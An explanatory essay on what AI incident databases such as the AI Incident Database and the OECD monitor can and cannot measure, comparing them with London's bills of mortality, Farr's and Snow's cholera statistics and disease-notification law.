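# What Routine Incident Statistics Can and Cannot Do for Governing AI Harms

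## What incident statistics are and where the AI figures come from

AI incident statistics are counts of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a cloned voice persuading a mother that someone has kidnapped her daughter, and a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot invented. Volunteers, researchers and international bodies collect such events, mostly from the news, and newspapers and policy reports cite the totals. The best-known series comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a US non-profit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the database's count at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count was below 100 a year until 2022.

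That is a rise of 55% in one year. AI may have become more harmful, but the figures could also have risen because people used AI about 50% more, journalists took more interest in it, or the database's editors worked through a backlog. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told TIME that some of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all of those reach the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

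### The terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm, or a more serious incident, but did not. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls this "near harm" and requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the safeguard worked and there is usually nothing to record.

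"Incident" has a different meaning in aviation, where it is a less serious event than an accident. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire. This is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Sean McGregor, the database's founder, chose "incident" for AI because "accident" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, such as deepfake fraud.

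The *case definition* is the written rule for which events to count. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. *Reporting probability* is the chance that a harmful event is recorded, and *completeness* is the share of all events meeting the case definition that are recorded.

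Reporting probability and completeness are easy to confuse. Reporting probability applies to a single event and varies enormously. A fatal robotaxi crash in San Francisco is almost certain to be recorded, while a pensioner's £200 loss to a deepfake advertisement has almost no chance of being recorded if the pensioner tells nobody. Completeness is a single figure for the whole record, which averages over these differences.

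### The equation behind every count

The terms fit together in one line:

**expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

A "report" here means one harmful event that reached the record. Suppose people use some AI product ten million times in a year, it does harm 20 times per million uses, and 5% of those harms get reported. The next year use triples, the product gets safer, and the press starts paying attention:

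- Year 1: 10 million uses × 20 harms per million × 5% = 10 reports
- Year 2: 30 million uses × 10 harms per million × 10% = 30 reports

Reports tripled, total harm rose 50%, from 200 events to 300, and harm per use halved. A newspaper could truthfully print "AI incidents triple", the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a product twice as safe, and a hospital treating the injured would see 50% more patients.

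The same arithmetic applies to the real figures, but nobody knows the three factors. The rise from 233 to 362 is about 55%. Growth of 55% in use could produce it if nothing else changed. So could a doubling of use combined with a 22% fall in the harm rate, or an increase in the reporting probability alone from 2% to 3.1%. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point: without separating the three factors, decision-makers cannot tell a rise in risk from growth in use or a burst of media coverage. McGregor is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

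The equation is almost true by definition, but it gives only the expected number of reports, and small numbers vary by chance. If harms occur independently of one another, a record expected to hold 10 reports will quite often hold 7 or 13. The equation also applies to only one kind of harm at a time. A total of 362 combines robotaxi collisions, deepfake scams and invented citations, each with its own exposure and its own chance of being noticed, and the total can rise merely because the mix has shifted towards harms that make good news stories. Finally, the equation has no term for entries that don't belong in the record. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records public allegations of harm and that its editors do not adjudicate every factual claim.

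### Four collections

The public totals of AI incidents come from four collections, one of which is built on another. A few laws now require companies to report the most serious incidents to authorities, but the totals do not draw on those reports.

McGregor started work on the **AI Incident Database** in late 2018, modelling it on the systematic collection of failures in aviation and nuclear power, and it opened in 2020. Anyone can submit an article. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event, that the event involved harm or near harm, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system (a but-for test). If the event is already on file, the editor attaches the new article to the existing entry. The database calls these articles "reports", a different sense from the one in the equation. It held 6,173 of them in May 2026, according to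 *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST (McGregor 2026). Entry numbers then stood a little above 1,470, so an average entry rests on about four articles.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database adds one to the total, however many people it affected. One recent entry concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another, from earlier in 2026, concerns scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to try to get a vet's fee out of a couple in Florida.

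The database also depends on very few people. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists 902 new incidents for Atherton and 93 for the next named contributor, so one editor's choice of what to read affects the statistics. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes an example from the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Reports of faked media around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases that foreign outlets had missed. Six of the resulting entries are dated 2025, so the count for 2025 was still growing in the summer of 2026, partly because of this search. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a place. Stanford HAI likewise notes that the totals for past years keep changing, and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

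**The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to compile this monitor from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day touch on AI. A small language model removes the plainly irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already on file and merges any that match.

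In one place the OECD says this procedure yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another it says 30. It has used the procedure only since November 2024 and is relabelling older entries to match. It also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and acknowledges that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A long court case could therefore be counted more than once.

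The software that labels entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can apply its labels loosely. The entries for early November 2026 include a German publisher's complaint that Google's AI summaries reduced news sites' traffic, labelled an incident, and a Turkish health office's warning against identifying mushrooms by app, labelled a hazard. The software also labelled as an incident a case in Singapore where a safety operator had to intervene when a self-driving vehicle nearly hit a schoolgirl. Nobody was harmed, so the case is a hazard under the OECD's own definitions.

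The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It covers controversies as well as harmful events, and algorithms and automation as well as AI, so an entry may record a public dispute with no easily identifiable injured party. The repository lists entries by the year they were added, according to its own description as quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Its yearly totals therefore reflect the compilers' activity, not the number of incidents that occurred each year.

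The **MIT AI Incident Tracker** classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. It grew out of a tool that Mylius (2025) built in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which used a language model to label each entry by type of risk and severity of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model now rates every incident on 13 kinds of harm, each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can involve several kinds of harm, so the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents. The scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

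MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of label quality in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least that well. The sample is tiny, but severity seems hard to rate from news reports, whether a person or a model does the rating. The tracker also inherits every gap in its source, the AI Incident Database, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges the sampling bias that comes with voluntary reporting. Because the tracker draws on the database, the same trend appearing in both is only one piece of evidence.

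| Collection | What one entry stands for | Latest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One event or connected episode of alleged harm or near harm | Entry numbers up to 1,828 in mid-November 2026; the true total is somewhat lower, since editors retire duplicates | AI Incident Database |
| OECD monitor | One cluster of news articles that software has labelled an incident or a hazard | About 18,873 in early November 2026 | OECD |
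| AIAAIC | One incident or controversy | "1,000+", undated | beSpacific |
| MIT tracker | One entry from the AI Incident Database, with added labels | 1,600 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |

The OECD total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's. In January 2026, the OECD monitor logged 435 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. Some of the gap reflects wider coverage, since the OECD's software reads many languages and can run continuously. Some comes from a looser case definition, and some is probably double counting, so the totals don't show that the OECD catches ten times as much of the world's AI harm. None of the four compilers publishes an estimate of completeness, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes to the gap.

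### Three uses of the same record

Whether any of this matters depends on how the record is used. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses that range from preventing repeats to estimating risks for insurers, and the data requirements for these uses differ greatly.

The AI Incident Database began as a way to *learn from single cases*. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) complains that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of failures. In one example, a recognition system mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate. An engineer building a similar system needs to hear of that error only once, whether the database recorded 90% of similar errors or 1%. The equation therefore hardly matters for this purpose, and Atherton's search of the Kosovan press was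 pure gain.

*Measuring how much harm there is* requires far more information. A regulator who wants the total number of harmed people has to divide the number of reports by the probability that a harm is reported. In the worked example, 10 reports at a probability of 5% imply 200 harms, but at 1% they would imply 1,000. An insurer who wants the harm per use must also divide by exposure, and usable exposure figures exist for only a few kinds of AI. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk on their own. That seems right, and it means that 362 is not even a rough estimate of how many people AI harmed in 2025.

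*Warning of change* is an intermediate case. It doesn't require knowing the probability that an incident is reported, as long as that probability stays constant, because a constant factor cancels out when one year is compared with the next. The probability is rarely constant, so the size of the change matters a good deal. A modest increase in press attention could by itself produce a 55% rise. Booth, using the MIT tracker's labels, found that reports of people using AI maliciously, above all for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Even if the chance of such a case being recorded had doubled, the number of cases would still have quadrupled. Booth also found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, although the overall count rose by more than half.

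## What the bills of mortality and disease notification achieved

London's bills of mortality were printed sheets listing the week's burials. The city first wanted them to warn of changes in the number of deaths, because plague kept coming back. *London Plague Statistics in 1665* (Bellhouse, 1998) traces the first known payment for compiling plague deaths to 1519. For most of the sixteenth century, officials counted deaths only during epidemics. A continuous weekly series began in December 1603 and lasted until the 1850s, though its quality declined.

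### Making the bills

Each parish had two women called searchers, usually poor widows, who had sworn to report truthfully. They learned of a death when the family had the church bell tolled or asked the sexton for a grave. They then viewed the body, questioned the household and named a cause of death. On Tuesday night the parish clerk took a count of the week's burials and christenings to the Company of Parish Clerks, which printed the bill on Wednesday and published it on Thursday to subscribers who paid four shillings a year. John Graunt, a haberdasher, described this routine in 1662 in the first serious study of the bills, which later appeared in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*.

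From 1629 the printed bills listed causes of death other than plague. The list for 1632 has 1,797 deaths from consumption, 470 from "teeth", 13 from "planet" (sudden deaths blamed on the stars) and one from being "affrighted".

The bills counted burials in Anglican churchyards, so they left out some deaths in London. *The London Bills of Mortality* (Christ, 2023) explains that they missed most religious dissenters and Jews, who had their own burial grounds, though some Quakers and Jews appear in parish registers and so probably in the bills too. The bills also missed bodies that families took to the country for burial. The area they covered stopped growing in 1636, while the city continued to expand. In August 1665 the naval official Samuel Pepys noted in his diary that the week's bill showed 7,496 dead, but that people feared the true number was near 10,000. He attributed the gap to the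 poor, who were too numerous to keep track of, and to the Quakers, who would not have a bell rung for their dead.

Within those limits, the totals were good. Bellhouse compared the bills with the surviving burial registers of up to 26 parishes and found correlations of 0.99 for 1603 and 1625 and 0.95 for 1636. The 1603 and 1625 figures each exclude one outlier. In 1625, the bill gave one parish 401 deaths where its register has 38, almost certainly because of an error in copying or adding. The comparison checks the clerks' arithmetic, but it can't reveal deaths that were never reported to the parish, or plague deaths that a family paid a searcher to record as something else.

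The Crown used the bills to decide whether the court should leave London, as it did in 1665 when it moved to Oxford. The city used them to decide on quarantines and theatre closures. Christ cites letters from 1603–4 in which a Venetian merchant, and a family wondering whether to flee, relied on the bills. Pepys sent for the bill on 7 September 1665, found 8,252 dead, 6,878 of them from plague, and concluded that the disease would continue. Five weeks later the plague figure fell by about 600, and he went home cheered. Graunt complained that most readers did little more than look at the foot of the page to see whether burials had gone up or down.

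### The invented plague of 1593

During the plague of 1665, London printers sold sheets comparing it week by week with the plagues of 1593, 1603, 1625 and 1636. Bellhouse shows that somebody made up the figures for 1593, except possibly some yearly totals.

Someone invented the weekly plague deaths for 1593. Successive numbers often have last digits that add up to ten, as in 927 and 893, then 983 and 797, then 651 and 449. The weekly figures don't add up to the printed total. The series starts on 17 March, which was a Saturday in 1593, but the bills came out on Thursdays, and 17 March was a Thursday in the other three plague years. A separate table of deaths by parish includes a church consecrated in 1622 and a plague hospital that builders had not finished by April 1595. The table's correlation with the real burial registers is −0.04.

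Bellhouse dates the weekly series to the autumn of 1636 and the parish table to 1665, but allows that the weekly series might be based on a genuine record that has been lost. The inventors knew roughly what an epidemic looks like, so the curve rises and falls plausibly. Graunt believed the weekly series was real and cited one of its jumps, though none of his main results depend on it. John Bell, the clerk of the company, warned in 1665 that "Ignorant Scribblers" were publishing false figures, yet an editor reprinted the parish table without question in 1759. By then the numbers had appeared in several places, and each printing made them look better supported.

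### What Graunt found

Graunt collected all the bills he could find and turned them into tables. His main sample of causes covers 229,250 deaths over twenty years.

John Graunt noticed that many causes of death accounted for a nearly constant share of burials from year to year. These included chronic diseases such as consumption and dropsy, and also drownings and suicides, which one might expect to be haphazard. Plague, smallpox and measles, by contrast, could kill ten times as many people in one year as in another. Graunt also counted 139,782 boys and 130,866 girls among the christenings from 1628 to 1661. He called this fourteen to thirteen, although his figures are closer to sixteen to fifteen, which is the ratio he found in a country parish in Hampshire.

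Graunt also published counts of feared causes of death so that people who dreaded them could judge their danger. Of the 229,250 dead, searchers had recorded 86 as murdered and 51 as starved, not counting infants at nurse. He could make this comparison because the bills covered ordinary deaths as well as dramatic ones. A database that includes only harmful AI events has no such total to compare them with.

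**The life table.** The bills gave no ages at death, so Graunt inferred them from the causes. They listed 71,124 deaths from conditions that he thought killed only small children, such as teething and convulsions. They also listed 12,210 deaths from smallpox, measles and similar diseases, and he guessed that half of these were children under six. Together that makes about 77,200 young children, or 36% of the 213,250 deaths that remain after excluding some 16,000 from plague.

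By Graunt's count, 64 of every 100 children conceived (he included stillbirths) reached the age of six. He supposed that one reached 76 and filled in the ages between: 40 alive at 16, 25 at 26, 16 at 36, 10 at 46, 6 at 56 and 3 at 66. The online biography *John Graunt* shows that these numbers closely follow a curve on which five-eighths of the survivors live through each further decade. A man of 20 would then be about as likely to die within ten years as a man of 45, which is absurd. The biography calls the table little more than guesswork, which is fair for the adult ages. But the 36% who died before six came from real counts, and the share surviving to each age is still used to describe populations.

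**The population of London.** Experienced men told Graunt that millions of people lived in the city. He pointed out that with about 15,000 burials a year, a population of six million would mean that only one person in 400 died annually. He then made his own estimate:

- About 12,000 births a year, at one child every two years, imply 24,000 women of childbearing age.
- Twice as many families as such women makes 48,000 families.
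- Eight people to a family, counting servants and lodgers, makes 384,000 people.

He checked the number of families in two other ways. In some parishes he found 3 deaths a year for every 11 families, which with 13,000 burials implies about 47,700 families. From a map he estimated 11,880 families inside the walls, where about a quarter of the burials took place, which implies about 47,500 in all. The three estimates of the number of families agree closely, but turning any of them into a population depends on the same guess of eight people per family. If the true figure were six, the population would be 288,000. Historians now put London's population at around 400,000 in the middle of the century, so the guess was a good one.

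In 1665 Graunt forecast how many people would die in the worst week of that year's plague. He estimated that London had grown by a factor of 13/8 since the plague of 1625, when about 5,200 people died in the worst week. That implied a peak of about 8,450 deaths, and the actual peak was 8,297. The forecast was close partly by luck, since the two plagues need not have been equally severe.

### Why crude data were enough

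Graunt knew his material was rough, and he asked questions that could be answered using broad categories of death. He argued that many distinctions in the bills were "but matter of sense". An untrained woman could tell that a man had drowned or that a corpse was badly wasted, and for many purposes it didn't matter whether a physician would have given the wasting the same name.

He also worked mostly with ratios. If the clerks missed one burial in ten every year, and missed men and women alike, the ratio of men to women and the share dying of consumption would still be right.

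The reporting probability did not always hold steady, though, and Graunt found that it had fallen for christenings. In 1659 the bills recorded 14,720 burials but only 5,670 christenings, although the two had once been nearly equal. To check whether births had really fallen, he looked at other entries that should rise and fall with them. Between 1631 and 1659, christenings fell from 8,288 to 5,670, but stillbirths and miscarriages rose slightly, from 410 to 421, and deaths in childbed doubled, from 112 to 226. Births had clearly not collapsed, and Graunt estimated the true number at about 11,500. Parents had stopped registering their children, chiefly because of the religious disputes of the 1640s and 1650s. He was less sure about rickets, because its new entry in the bills might have meant a new disease or only a new name.

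### Civil registration and Farr's classes

An 1836 act of Parliament replaced this parish system with a state one from 1837. Local registrars recorded deaths rather than burials, whatever the dead person's religion. They noted the person's name, sex, age and occupation, and the place, date and cause of death, so readers no longer had to infer age from causes of death such as teething.

William Farr, a medical practitioner who had studied statistics on the Continent, ran the statistical work of the new General Register Office. Doctors and relatives reported causes of death in their own words, so he had to group the causes before he could compare districts. He put epidemic and contagious diseases in their own class, separate from diseases of particular organs and violent deaths. His scheme is an ancestor of today's International Classification of Diseases.

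Farr's classification of cholera assumed a theory of its cause. He placed it in the epidemic class, which he called "zymotic", from the Greek for fermentation. According to *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001), he believed that a specific non-living substance caused each of these diseases by a process like fermentation, and that most such substances entered through the lungs.

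### Cholera and the height of the ground

Cholera killed 53,293 people in England in 1849, out of a population of 17 million. Farr's 1852 report, excerpted in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, followed the deaths day by day across the country and was the first government publication of its kind.

In London Farr found a pattern that delighted him: the lower a district lay, the more of its people died. He expressed it as a formula:

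**C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8)**

Here C is the number of cholera deaths per 10,000 people in a district with an average height of e feet above the high-water mark of the Thames, and C′ and e′ are the same figures for a district chosen for comparison. Start at the waterline with 174 deaths. At 90 feet the formula gives 174 × 12.8 / 102.8, or about 22. The observed figure was 22. Eyler reports the whole series:

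| Height (feet) | Deaths per 10,000 by the formula | Observed deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr thought deaths fell with height because rotting matter in the river and the wet soil gave off vapours that thinned as they rose. The air would therefore be foulest at the waterline and improve quickly over the first few feet, matching the pattern of deaths. In 1852 he left open whether the poison entered by air or water, but he leaned strongly towards air.

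The pattern passed the tests a careful reader would set today. Liverpool's medical officer grouped the city's districts by height and found the same law. It also held in the next London epidemic. Early in that epidemic, *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) reported 31 deaths per 100,000 below 20 feet and 3 between 80 and 100 feet, with Marylebone the only exception. Afterward, *Results of the Cholera in 1854* (1855) stated that an insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 for £1,000 of cover on a person living below 20 feet and £2 for the same cover on a person living above 100 feet.

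John Snow, a London doctor, started from the symptoms of cholera. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), he explained that the disease begins in the gut and not with general illness, so the patient must have swallowed its cause. The cause multiplies in the gut and leaves with the patient's evacuations, which then get into food and water.

Two towns had already run the experiment unintentionally by changing their water supplies, and Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply* emphasized their results. Exeter lost 347 people to cholera in 1832, moved its water intake upstream of its sewers, and lost 44 in 1849. Hull replaced a scanty supply of clean spring water with a plentiful one from a sewage-filled river, and its cholera deaths rose from about 300 to 1,178. Farr printed these figures in his report and called Snow's theory in many respects the most important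 yet proposed, but he still preferred the theory that cholera spread through the air.

South London offered a better test because two water companies competed there house by house. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake up the Thames, beyond most of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew its water at Battersea. Snow found that in the first four weeks of the 1854 epidemic, deaths per house supplied were fourteen times as high among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers as among Lambeth's. *Locating disease spread* recounts that in the same year he got the addresses of people who had died around Broad Street in Soho from the Registrar-General's office. He used them to trace that outbreak to a public pump.

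Snow's contemporaries had reason to hesitate. He knew how many houses each company served, but not how many people. His ratio of fourteen also covered all the customers of both companies, including those outside the streets where the pipes ran side by side. The reviewer E. A. Parkes noticed this and objected that the two companies' areas differed in elevation, income and housing. In 1832, some men had also swallowed discharges from cholera patients and stayed well, which seemed to count against Snow's theory.

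Farr did more than anyone to settle the matter. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* notes that official data covered what believers in bad air thought important, such as elevation, until Farr added the source of victims' water in 1853. He asked every London water company where it drew its supply, published deaths by company, and had registrars in South London ask about the water after each cholera death. In 1866 his returns showed deaths concentrated among customers of the East London company, which investigators found had been illegally pumping from a contaminated reservoir. Farr then accepted that water was the main route, though he never gave up his elevation law.

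The law worked so well because low districts tended to drink from the dirtier, downstream stretches of the Thames, so height was partly a proxy for water quality. In a modern regression on Farr's 1849 figures, height, water supply and poverty each still have an independent effect, so the pattern was not a fluke. Farr's counts were sound and his formula fitted them, but he inferred the wrong cause.

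That mattered more for some uses than for others. The insurer would have made money, but officials who acted on the bad-air theory did great harm when, for a time in the 1840s and 1850s, towns banned cesspits and sent their waste straight into the rivers. Someone who finds that AI incidents rise closely with the number of AI products on sale should likewise ask what else rises with that number before deciding what to restrict.

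### Paying doctors to report

A town learns of an infection from its death register only after someone has died of it. The Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889 was meant to give earlier warning. It required both the attending doctor and the head of the household to report any case of a listed disease to the local medical officer of health. The list included smallpox, cholera, diphtheria, scarlet fever, typhus and typhoid. The officer could then have the house disinfected or arrange for the patient to go to an isolation hospital.

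The local authority paid the doctor two shillings and sixpence for each case reported from private practice, and one shilling for a case seen as medical officer of a public institution. A doctor who failed to report could be fined up to forty shillings. Many doctors had opposed the duty to report as a breach of confidence, and the fee made it easier to accept.

The act applied in London at once, but elsewhere each district could choose whether to adopt it. A second act, in 1899, extended it to the whole of England and Wales. National totals from the years between can mislead because they depend on how many districts had adopted the act. For example, if the districts under the act grew from 40% to 80% of the population while the disease stayed just as common, reported cases would double.

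National reporting in the United States grew even more slowly. In 1878 Congress told the Marine Hospital Service, the forerunner of the Public Health Service, to gather reports of cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever from American consuls abroad, so that ports could quarantine ships. In 1893 Congress added weekly reports from states and cities. The first annual summary, for 1912, covered only 19 states, the District of Columbia and Hawaii, and all the states were taking part by 1928. State law requires doctors and laboratories to report to their state, but the states still pass the figures to the federal government voluntarily.

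### From a list to a test

Notification rules that list specific diseases don't cover new ones. By the 1980s the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries warn one another of outbreaks, required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002, the regulations did not oblige China to report it.

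The revised regulations of 2005, in force since 2007, put a test beside the list. Four diseases always count, among them smallpox and SARS. For any other event, a government asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would qualify on the first two questions, even before anyone had identified a virus.

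A test that asks whether an event is unusual is useful for warning but produces poor counts. Two health ministries can judge the same event differently, so a rise in notifications may reflect more outbreaks or more cautious ministries. A fixed list would miss many AI harms because they are new, but a test used in its place is unlikely to produce annual figures that can be compared reliably.

The 2005 regulations also let the WHO act on reports from unofficial sources and ask governments to confirm them. At the end of December 2019, its China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the next day the WHO asked China for details. Editors of AI incident databases also start from what they find online, but companies are not required to answer their questions.

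### What these systems had and AI reporting mostly lacks

Graunt could estimate the living population from burials because everyone dies exactly once. Medical officers in the 1890s also had a census. There is no census of people exposed to AI systems, and a person may use a dozen such systems in a day or be scored by one without knowing it.

The events were also easy to recognise. Even a searcher who mistook the cause of a death could tell that someone had died. AI harms can be harder for victims to recognise. A job applicant whom screening software rejects unfairly sees only a polite refusal, and someone who loses money to a cloned voice may go on believing that the voice was real.

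Both the bills and disease notification also made reporting somebody's job. Searchers earned a groat (fourpence) for each body and Victorian doctors half a crown for each case, and both faced punishment for neglecting the duty. For most AI harms, the nearest equivalent is a journalist, who reports what will interest readers, or a volunteer with time to spare. Robotaxis are an exception in nearly every respect. Their operators log the miles driven, collisions are hard to miss, and the US road safety regulator can demand reports and order recalls.

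Finally, the reports went to people who could act on them. London's magistrates could quarantine an infected household. In 1866, when Farr's figures pointed to one water company, investigators could examine its reservoirs, and deaths in East London fell sharply after the company changed its supply. By contrast, an incident database editor who noticed forty entries about the same voice-cloning product could write to the company but could not compel it to reply.

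## Deciding what counts as an incident and keeping the rule fixed

Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his mother to ask for money. She goes to her bank to send it, but a clerk talks her out of it. The AI Incident Database would record this as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard, not an incident. Because the two collections define incidents differently, any difference between their totals partly reflects those definitions.

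### Actual harm and narrow escapes

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's version. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
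- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. The OECD also defines serious incidents, such as those that cause a death, and disasters, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. It lets each country decide what "serious" means, and the laws that require companies to report incidents set their own thresholds.

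The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents and puts dangers that have not yet produced an event in a separate category, "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explained that such submissions had piled up in the review queue because they described a risk but no event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on a definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and its own definition includes near misses.

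Including hazards changes the totals a good deal. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, so counting both raises the total by 58%. Near misses are worth collecting, but a compiler should keep them in a separate column so that a change in how editors treat them doesn't alter the count of harms.

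### How much the AI has to contribute

The OECD definition covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". The AI Incident Database uses a but-for test, which excludes harm that would probably have happened without the AI system. If a swindler uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a letter that would have fooled the victim anyway, the fraud fails the database's test, but a broad reading of "indirectly" could include it.

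Atherton and McGregor also exclude cases where AI is only the context for the harm. If a company collects data on its employees to train a model, and the data leak because of an ordinary mistake in access controls, the database does not record an AI incident.

The database's test requires a guess about what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can establish for certain, for example, whether a person who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would otherwise have lived. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that such uncertainty is unavoidable. The editors work from news stories and court papers, so they can't get some of the facts that exist. Other facts are unavailable to anyone, for example because the operator didn't keep adequate logs or someone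 destroyed them. A legal duty to report would help with the first problem but not the second.

The editors respond by recording the doubt. One classification scheme used on the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and stores the supporting passage and the annotator's reasoning. In another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, annotators answer "maybe" when they can't tell AI from ordinary automation, according to the AI Incident Database's instructions.

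The OECD's reporting form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), similarly lets the person reporting choose among several links between the system and the harm, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. An analyst can then count only the incidents the system directly caused, count all of them, and see whether the two series move together, which would be impossible if the form recorded the link only as a yes or no.

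### Which systems and which harms

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI Incident Database defines AI by capabilities commonly associated with human intelligence. This definition is easier to understand but less stable, because people tend to stop thinking of a capability as intelligent once they are used to it. Under both definitions, some systems are hard to classify, such as a welfare office's fraud-scoring program that combines a statistical model with fixed rules.

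The OECD's list of harms is broad. Financial losses count as harm to property, and copyright infringement during training can count before anyone has used the finished model. The AI Incident Database also accepts many kinds of harm, but it excludes ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints is not an incident unless it does something worse, such as interrupting emergency care. A legal citation invented by a chatbot is usually a product error in a private draft and becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. Whether a model's mistake counts can therefore depend on how carefully somebody checked its output.

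The experts in the MIT tracker's pilot test often disagreed about severity, but it can be hard to judge even whether any harm occurred. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators disagreed about harms even after repeated work on the definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. Intangible harms, such as damage to someone's dignity, were especially difficult because it is often unclear whether they occurred or merely could have.

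The extent of harm is often missing. The OECD form has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country and the number of people affected are optional. This keeps the form short, but an authority that collected only the mandatory answers could not plot incidents by year or say how many people they had hurt. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more questions mandatory. Anyone building statistics should require the date, country and number of people affected, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

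Databases also need a rule for dating incidents, because the timing of a harm can be unclear. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the harm began or ended. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the event if it can, then the date harm first occurred, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit or news story. A batch of lawsuits about old events can therefore produce a false peak in the year of filing.

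### Events, victims and news stories

The Dutch case is one entry in the AI Incident Database, though each family could have had its own. Another single entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot following more than a dozen fatal crashes. One story can also have several entries. If a disinformation campaign includes a deepfake with its own date, target and consequences, Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for the campaign and another for the deepfake. That helps a reader searching for either, but someone adding up entries counts the deepfake twice.

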